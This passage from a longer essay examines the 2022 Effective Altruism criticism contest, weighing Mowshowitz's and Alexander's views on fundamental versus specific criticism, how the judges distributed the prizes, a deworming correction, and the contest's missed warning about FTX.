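If the commenters are right, physics needed both kinds of work. Somebody had to question the foundations to produce the new theory, and precise measurements then gave others a reason to believe it. Vulcan also shows that waiting for complaints to pile up can fail, because people can explain away each error separately as long as nobody asks whether the framework is at fault. In Alexander's favour, archpawn thought that looking for elegance would not get people very far outside maths and physics.

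### The cardinals and the pastor

A commenter called Kronopath defended Mowshowitz by comparing the contest to a hypothetical one in which the Catholic Church invited essays on its own sins. The Church would hint in the fine print that a panel of cardinals would decide what counted as a sin, according to the teachings of Jesus. This would put off anyone who thought the Church had misunderstood Jesus, or that his teachings were themselves mistaken. Kronopath had briefly considered entering the EA contest but stayed out for the reasons Mowshowitz gave. This is direct evidence, though from only one person, that someone else read the announcement as Mowshowitz did and acted on it.

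Alexander thought the analogy was good and offered another. A new pastor asks the congregation for criticism, hoping to hear that he sings off-key or that the church picnic never has enough food. If somebody tells him there is no God, he can fairly say that he wanted a different kind of criticism. Alexander attached two conditions: the pastor must say beforehand what he is asking for, and must at some point have thought responsibly about whether God exists. Alexander had not checked exactly what the EA contest wanted, but said he would be "basically fine" with it asking for some kinds of criticism and not others.

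This brings Alexander close to Mowshowitz, who would have been content with a fact-checking contest if the organisers had called it one. The two still disagree about whether EA met the conditions. On the first, the organisers' rules allowed philosophical criticism as well as practical advice, so Alexander's defence suits a narrower contest than the one they announced. The second condition is harder to judge. EA includes professional philosophers who have argued about utilitarianism for years, but Mowshowitz complained that the movement treats the question as something newcomers discuss before moving on.

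Alexander also wrote that he was not claiming EA welcomes sweeping criticism in order to avoid specific criticism, a stronger claim that readers might take from his essay. He wrote that this would be the same cynical story in reverse. His impression was that EA would really like to know if it was doing something wrong.

### Two distinctions

Mowshowitz and Alexander were partly arguing about different things. Mowshowitz distinguished fundamental criticism from criticism within EA's framework, while Alexander distinguished criticism of a particular decision or programme from criticism of a whole way of thinking. Mowshowitz still "strongly" agreed with the organisers' preference for focused work, provided that readers could then generalise from it.

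The two distinctions combine in four ways:

| | Specific | General |
|---|---|---|
| Within-framework | Sempere: one grant programme was less effective than the funder's others | Alex, a commenter on Alexander's essay: aid to poor countries often props up violent or corrupt governments |
| Fundamental | Keeping a kidney does not mean valuing one's own life above thousands of others | Mowshowitz: people's preference for good things close to home is a feature and not a bug |

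Alex's criticism would disrupt far more of EA's work than Sempere's, but both appeal to something EA already cares about. If either is right, EA should move its money but can keep its principles. Mowshowitz instead disputes the principle that people should not put themselves and those near them first, without singling out any grant as a mistake.

The kidney example is a specific criticism of a fundamental assumption, a kind of criticism that is easy to overlook. In an essay on EA, the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen (2022) quotes the philosopher Peter Singer's account of Zell Kravinsky, an investor who gave away most of a $45 million fortune and then donated a kidney to a stranger. Kravinsky put the risk of dying from the operation at 1 in 4,000. He reasoned that if he refused to donate to a stranger who would certainly die without the kidney, he would be valuing his own life at more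 than 4,000 times the stranger's.

A critic within the framework would check the inputs. Nielsen has a friend who donated a kidney after reading that the risk was 1 in 3,000, which would lower the ratio to 3,000. The ratio falls further if the kidney adds only some years to the stranger's life. A fundamental critic could accept all the numbers and still reject the conclusion by arguing that people have a special claim to their own bodies. Somebody who keeps a kidney would then be exercising that claim, not judging whose life is worth more. Nielsen writes that donating would violate his sense of "somatic integrity", though he does not build a criticism on it. The fundamental critic's argument concerns one identifiable calculation, and readers can check whether the conclusion follows, but only by reasoning about ethics instead of collecting data.

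The contest drew at least one piece of roughly this type. The judge technicalities named Magnus Vinding's reply to Toby Ord's case against negative utilitarianism as one of the best entries he disagreed with. Negative utilitarianism is the view that reducing suffering matters more than adding happiness. Vinding was criticising a single text, but the subject was what people should value. The judge still disagreed with Vinding but found Ord's post "surprisingly weak".

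Alexander compared Sempere's review, which was specific and within the framework, with Remmelt's post, which was general and at least partly fundamental, so either difference could explain the different reactions. In response to the psychiatric example, Mowshowitz said that the conference sessions were almost entirely performative, and that people could replace "psychiatry" with another profession and find the same talks elsewhere. He thought someone who really questioned psychiatry at the conference would get funny looks and then be ignored. On this view, the sessions were general but not fundamental, because most of the audience already agreed with them.

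Alexander is probably right that people resist criticism more when it names their own decisions, but that doesn't mean a movement can do without criticism of its assumptions. A hundred reviews like Sempere's could all be correct and still rest on the same mistaken view of what the grants are for.

### EA judo

In an essay first released on 2 June 2022, the day after the organisers published the contest rules, Nielsen explained why so much criticism stays within EA's framework. Critics often say that EA recommends the wrong thing, for example that malaria nets are a mistake or that EA neglects science and creativity because they are hard to measure. Nielsen argued that these are not fundamental critiques, because EA's central idea is to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and anyone who argues that something else would do more good is taking part in that project. He called this way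 of answering critics "EA judo" and thought it could be used against at least half of the outside criticism he had heard.

*Framing Criticisms of Effective Altruism* (2015) described the pattern before Mowshowitz named it. The usual argument is as follows: X is important, EA ignores X, therefore EA is flawed. The post argues that if X really is important, it follows only that EA should focus on X. It allows that such criticism works better against the EA community than against the idea of EA.

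Nielsen admired this flexibility and compared it to the way science keeps improving its answers. But he thought EA judo could be overused. Defenders of communism and of free markets have both said that failed experiments were not the real thing. They sometimes have a point, but if the failures continue, something must be wrong with the principles themselves. Nielsen argued that being able to work in practice is part of what makes a principle good.

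Nielsen and Alexander partly agree, since both would let practical failures build up into a case against something larger. Nielsen adds that someone has to be willing to count those failures against the principle. EA judo makes this less likely because it turns each failure into a suggestion for improvement.

Replacing fundamental criticism with specific criticism also works badly for the kidney argument. A defender of EA could reply that people who feel obliged to give up their organs will burn out, so a sensible effective altruist would let them keep both kidneys. The critic and the defender then agree about what to do, but the critic's reason has been lost, as Mowshowitz feared would happen with steelmanning.

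### "Deep" and "shallow" critiques

A similar complaint reappeared after FTX collapsed. *Doing EA Better* (2023), written by about ten people in EA under the name ConcernedEAs, argued that the movement welcomes "shallow" critiques and resists "deep" ones. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, also by ConcernedEAs, gives the suggestion that EA should rate some intervention 12% higher as an example of a shallow critique. Deep critiques suggest that EA gets something fundamental wrong, and they often criticise powerful people, sound as if an outsider wrote them, or come from a different political position.

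This definition mixes a critique's content with its tone and whom it offends. The main illustration was a contest entry warning about conflicts of interest and EA's reliance on cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of career damage. The warning was serious, but a person could accept every EA principle and still agree with it. The example fits Alexander's view at least as well as Mowshowitz's, because the danger came from criticising identifiable, wealthy people.

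Forum readers asked for a concrete example of a high-quality deep critique that EA had not considered properly, and one reader answered with the same entry. Another objected that the post never separates good critiques from bad ones. This reader said EA might have rejected anti-capitalist arguments because they were weak, and suspected that the post's aim was for EA to become "more generically leftist, and less analytical". A third had found people in charities and academia much pricklier about criticism than people in EA.

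These are reasonable objections. Rejecting a fundamental criticism after examining it is not evidence that EA is closed-minded, and ConcernedEAs offer little evidence about which criticisms were properly examined. Their advice about contests is more persuasive. They thought contests suited "highly specific shallow critiques" and should be one tool among many, and they warned EA against citing such contests as proof that it was dealing with criticism. They also suggested offering known critics something like a year's funding to write long critiques, which would give people who reject EA's foundations the time that the contest's schedule did not.

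## What the judges rewarded and what they passed over

Before the judging, Mowshowitz wrote that what won would be "an informative experiment". The experiment was rough, because nobody ran a second contest with different wording for comparison, and he didn't say beforehand which winners would count as evidence against his view. But the organisers gave their reasons for almost every prize, and several judges wrote about their own favourites, so the evidence includes more than the list of winners.

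### Insiders as judges

Mowshowitz worried that consensus and social pressure would matter on such a large panel, even though no judge had a veto. He also worried that the judges were all EA insiders who probably accepted the core principles, which he noticed only when somebody raised it on Twitter, partly because he had taken it for granted. He thought such a panel would deter people who knew that insiders would not want to hear their criticism, which is often the most important. A Forum reader who heard about the contest too late to enter compared the arrangement to being "judge in your own trial".

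Mowshowitz also conceded that insiders could reasonably answer the guiding question. An outsider can't tell whether people in EA have changed their minds, and an entry that all the insiders reject has probably not changed insiders' minds. He thought insider judges became a serious problem if they scored entries on the seven virtues or worried about what a prize would seem to endorse. His objection to the panel therefore depends largely on his objection to the criteria.

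The worry about consensus looks weaker given how the judging went. The judges cast nearly 800 votes on 341 submissions, an average of fewer than two and a half per entry, and some honourable mentions received only two. Gavin Leech and Bruce Tsai, who joined the panel late, together cast more than a quarter of the votes. The organisers also wrote that they had avoided rewarding only entries that satisfied everyone, because that would favour uncontroversial work. A challenge to EA's basic framework could therefore win if some judges strongly supported it, even if others had doubts. But when only two judges read an entry, the chances of an unusual argument depend heavily on who those judges are.

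### The prizes

The organisers disqualified about 45 of the 341 submissions, usually because they predated the March cutoff. About 60 became finalists. The judges gave $120,000 to 31 entries: $65,000 in top prizes, $35,000 to seven runners-up and $20,000 in honourable mentions. That was all the money awarded, so nobody won the extra $100,000 on offer for work likely to change EA's course. A commenter on Zvi's Twitter transcript had suggested that the surest test of the contest's sincerity was whether Benquo, a critic of EA, got $100,000, though another commenter thought that was too much for one person.

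Alex Bates, who posts as Froolow and is a self-described relative outsider to EA, received $25,000 for two posts. Bates rebuilt the cost-effectiveness model used by GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and criticised GiveWell for not analysing how uncertain the model's results were. The judges weren't sure that any of GiveWell's recommendations should change as a result.

Jennifer Lin received $20,000 for a review of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts when very capable AI might arrive. One of its benchmarks for the computing power required is the evolution of brains. Lin questioned whether the AI designs of 2022 could scale that far, and whether evolution provides an upper limit on the computing power needed.

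Lukas Gloor also received $20,000, for a framework for population ethics, which concerns decisions that affect who will exist. Gloor starts from individual decision-makers, whereas philosophers usually start from an account of what is objectively good. In his framework, everyone has to follow a "minimal morality", roughly "don't be a jerk", and the rest is largely up to them.

The runners-up included Sempere's review of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants and an anonymous review of CEA's community-building work. The judges praised Sempere for "hitting up", or criticising a powerful target. Several panelists had ties to CEA, and the organisers wrote that judges with conflicts of interest had stepped aside. The runners-up also included Nielsen's essay and Tyler Alterman's account of adopting, and later abandoning, an all-consuming consequentialism, the view that only the results of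 actions matter.

### How much of the money went to fundamental criticism

Vandaele (2025), in *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism*, shared an essay by Bob Jacobs, who used to be closely involved in EA. Jacobs wrote that the prizes look like strong evidence that EA rewards criticism, but that the picture becomes more complicated when one looks at who won and lost. In a comment dated 24 April 2025, a reader called Yarrow went through the summaries of the winners and counted only four as criticism of EA itself:

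- Alterman's essay ($5,000)
- Nielsen's essay ($5,000)
- Abraham Rowe's *Critiques of EA that I want to read* ($1,000)
- a post about disillusionment with EA by a writer called Helen ($1,000)

Yarrow looked for arguments that a sceptical outsider would make, or that might make a member think less of EA or consider leaving. Yarrow left out Mowshowitz's entry because it criticised the contest rather than EA. Yarrow did not judge the quality of the other winners.

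Yarrow's test is reasonable, but it differs from asking which entries dispute EA's basic assumptions. Rowe's post lists critiques he hoped other people would write, and Helen's describes how members can deal with disillusionment, for instance by keeping up connections outside EA. Neither mainly argues against EA's foundations. Gloor's entry fails the test, presumably because few people would leave a movement over a technical framework for population ethics. But utilitarians need some account of which outcomes are best, and Gloor denies that ethics has to begin with one. Richard Pettigrew, who received an honourable mention, set out arguments against expected utility theory, the standard rule for weighing outcomes by their probability, on the grounds that people may reasonably be averse to risk.

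| What counts | Winners | Prize money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of EA itself, by Yarrow's test | Alterman, Nielsen, Rowe, Helen | $12,000 | 10% |
| Yarrow's four plus Gloor | Alterman, Nielsen, Rowe, Helen, Gloor | $32,000 | 27% |
| Disputes a basic assumption, read generously | Gloor, Alterman, Nielsen, Pettigrew | $31,000 | 26% |
| Examines the work of a named organisation | Bates's two posts and seven other entries | $44,000 | 37% |

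The answer depends almost entirely on whether the third row includes Gloor. Without him, its entries received $11,000, or 9% of the money. There is a case for leaving him out. The judges liked that his framework gives effective altruism moral force without overwhelming pressure to optimise, so it could be read as a friendlier foundation for EA rather than an attack on it.

These figures don't show whether the judges were biased, because neither Yarrow nor the organisers counted how many of the eligible entries were fundamental. If only one entry in twenty challenged EA's assumptions, 10% of the money would be twice their share of the entries.

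### The judges' reasons

Mowshowitz's own entry received an honourable mention and $1,000. It fell short of second prize, on which he had opened a prediction market. The judges liked how he used a concrete case to get at unspoken assumptions, and particularly liked his list of 21 of them as a starting point for discussion. They thought the post was long and "a bit convoluted", and many of them disagreed with its claims about criticism. They directed readers to Alexander's essay for another view. Because the post was about the contest itself, every judge had a conflict of interest and the organisers couldn't apply their usual rule, though at least one judge still stepped aside.

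The judges also complained that the post lacked recommendations that many people in EA would find actionable. This was the criterion Mowshowitz had objected to most, and the judges made the same complaint about other challenges to EA's thinking. They thought Nielsen's essay was weaker for not suggesting an alternative to EA, found many of Alterman's recommendations vague, and wrote that Pettigrew's conclusions weren't very actionable. So the judges counted a missing solution against an entry, even though the organisers had said it was fine just to point out a problem.

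The judges did not always give practical usefulness much weight. They called Gloor's entry "very abstract", with only a few practical suggestions, and they criticised Lin for giving little help to people who have to make decisions before the arguments are settled. Mowshowitz was right that the criterion would affect the judging, but both entries still won top prizes.

One panelist suspected that the more an entry criticised EA's foundations, the less likely it was to make crisp recommendations. Laying new foundations and deriving clear actions are each a lot of work, so few writers manage both in one piece. This was speculation, but if it is correct, it is some of the best support for Mowshowitz in the episode. Judges who gave even modest credit for practical advice would have unintentionally put fundamental critics at a disadvantage, almost regardless of the announcement's tone.

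Leech, who posts on the Forum as technicalities, offered another partial explanation for why the winners might not seem fundamental. He argued that really fundamental criticism does not move people when they read it. It slightly changes what they notice afterwards, and over about three years they become a different person. By then they have forgotten the original post and feel no gratitude to its author. He named the judges' own weakness as a smaller part of the reason.

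Leech's claim is convenient for a judge and hard to test, but it raises a problem that Mowshowitz overlooked. If he is right, a panel that has to report within weeks whether an entry changed its mind will miss much of the best fundamental criticism, even if the panel ignores the seven virtues, as Mowshowitz wanted.

Leech's own choices show how far the prizes could depart from the guiding question. The two entries he named as the best at changing his mind received only $1,000 each. Before reading Étienne Fortier-Dubois's essay on aesthetics, Leech had thought the complaint that EA lacks good aesthetics was incredibly shallow. Afterward, he wrote that he would not call the subject frivolous again. Elizabeth Van Nostrand's piece on vegan nutrition persuaded him, after ten years as a vegan, that the movement had got its messaging about diet wrong. He also thought the judges had "robbed" *Bad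 Omens in Current Community Building*, which fell just below the prize threshold. It criticized EA's recruitment and was written by somebody who had looked into the movement and decided not to join.

One judge, Xuan, who described holding minority views in EA as a leftist and a non-consequentialist, "basically" agreed with Mowshowitz's criticisms of the contest. Xuan had doubted that it would attract thoughtful foundational critiques and was pleasantly surprised, but still thought that important classes of criticism were missing, especially well-informed criticism from the left. An entry on demographics and power in EA won nothing, though Xuan would have given it at least $5,000. It examined how GiveWell chooses its "moral weights", the numbers it uses to compare different benefits, and recommended more democratic ways of making such ethical decisions.

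Xuan also liked Nielsen's idea of a second panel of judges strongly opposed to EA, perhaps united by some other ideology. Such a panel couldn't say whether people in EA had changed their minds, for the reason Mowshowitz gave. But comparing its choices with the insiders' would show which criticisms insiders tend to undervalue, which the actual contest couldn't do. Even so, Xuan ended up more optimistic about the contest's format than before.

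### A correction worth millions

The clearest practical result came from an entry that accepted EA's framework and won $1,000. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant re-examined GiveWell's estimate of the benefits of deworming (treating people for parasitic worms). They argued that GiveWell had not accounted enough for the benefits fading over time. Alex Cohen replied for GiveWell that accounting more fully for this would make deworming look less cost-effective, and that making the change earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants.

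The money GiveWell would have moved is at least sixteen times the whole prize fund. The correction's value depends on how much more good that money would have done elsewhere, so this figure doesn't measure it. GiveWell also had doubts about the paper's method, which might overstate how quickly the benefits fade. Still, no fundamental entry has a comparable figure.

This supports Alexander's view that specific criticism gets results. It fits less well with his claim that people find specific criticism more threatening, because GiveWell publicly thanked its critics and opened its own contest to invite more. GiveWell may be unusual. The organisers suggested that projects are easier to criticise usefully when they are open about their reasoning, as they thought GiveWell was.

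Comparing results in this way also favours criticism that works within the existing framework. GiveWell can put a dollar figure on a mistake in its model because it has already settled what the model is for. If somebody persuaded it that the model measured the wrong thing, it would have no agreed unit for stating the gain.

### Writers who stayed out

A commenter under the results said they had wanted to write "a fundamental, paradigmatic critique of EA" in 2022, but had been unsure it would be welcome, citing Mowshowitz's post, and had found the task overwhelming. Another said that entering had not really occurred to them because the contest was "obviously going to be an in-frame thing" that could not reward anything outside EA's framework. Kronopath had given a similar reason for not entering.

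Three people out of an unknown number is weak evidence, and these accounts are not independent of Mowshowitz. The first commenter's doubts came at least partly from reading him, so his warning may have deterred someone the announcement alone would not have. The second commenter seems to have judged the contest itself, so better wording might have made no difference.

Some critics would have stayed away regardless. Xuan noted that EA's most vocal online opponents had not taken part and asked why anyone would try to improve a movement they wanted to disappear.

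### FTX

*The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, published under the name Sven Rone, won nothing, though ConcernedEAs later used it as an example of a deep critique. Rone argued that relying on very rich donors gave EA a reason to accept views that suited those donors. The main example was 80,000 Hours, which had covered Bankman-Fried very favourably although he was a major donor to the EA causes it was part of. A panelist later listed the entry among unrewarded submissions worth reading, but admitted some hesitation about including it.

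When the results came out, FTX was still in business, and another Forum reader wished somebody had examined the ethics of Bankman-Fried's wealth. The reader asked whether any of it came from fees on scams or money laundering, and why people in EA weren't more curious. On 17 November, after FTX collapsed, a commenter under *Announcing a contest* asked whether the revelations called for reconsidering the contest. *Doing EA Better* reported that the collapse and other recent scandals had left a sizeable portion of EA's members disillusioned, or at least much more critical of the movement.

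EA had asked for important criticism, received a warning about its most prominent donor, and given the prizes to other people. This does not prove that Mowshowitz was right, because the entry warned about conflicts of interest, not fraud, and a prize would not have uncovered what was happening inside FTX. At most, it might have led some organisations to praise Bankman-Fried less and depend on him less.

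The case fits Alexander's view just as well, since Rone's targets were a particular rich man and the organisations that had promoted him. The organisers' caution about criticising individuals would also have discouraged anyone who wanted to go further than Rone did. However, the judges gave $5,000 each to critics of Open Philanthropy and CEA, so they were willing to reward criticism of powerful institutions. Perhaps they were warier when the target was a person, or perhaps they just thought the entry was weaker, but we can't tell which from one case.

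### Later verdicts

Mowshowitz eventually called his post "largely a failed experiment". He had enjoyed writing it, and its core idea still seemed important to him, but he didn't think it had changed minds or had lasting value. Given the choice again, he wouldn't bother writing it. He added that winning a lesser prize had "in a sense" proved his point. That seems too easy, since he could also have taken winning nothing as proof that EA ignores such criticism.

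This verdict surprised a LessWrong reader, who thought the post had "aged incredibly well". The reader pointed out that the contest had done nothing to prevent the FTX disaster, and that the judges had given the top prizes to long, well-formatted essays with incremental suggestions and ignored the entry on conflicts of interest. That description fits Bates's posts better than Gloor's, which the judges called an "ambitious reconceptualization of a key field of ethics". The reader also called the post prophetic, but that gives it too much credit, because Mowshowitz was warning about EA's assumptions, not its donors.

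The organisers had written that criticism is useful only if it leads to actual changes. Sempere won an honourable mention for a private critique of an unnamed organisation, and in this one case they encouraged the author to report within twelve months on how the critique had been addressed, or to publish it if its main claims had not been addressed.

By 2025 the argument had shifted to how people respond to criticism after reading it. In the comments on Vandaele's post about proposals to make EA more democratic, Larks objected to critics repeating old proposals without addressing the reasons people had rejected them. Vandaele thought that whether people engaged with a critique's proposals mattered more than whether the critique was new. Another commenter, Jason, doubted that the community had rejected most of the proposals. He remembered the earlier discussions as inconclusive, and thought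 the lack of action showed only that the few people able to act were unconvinced or had more important things to do.
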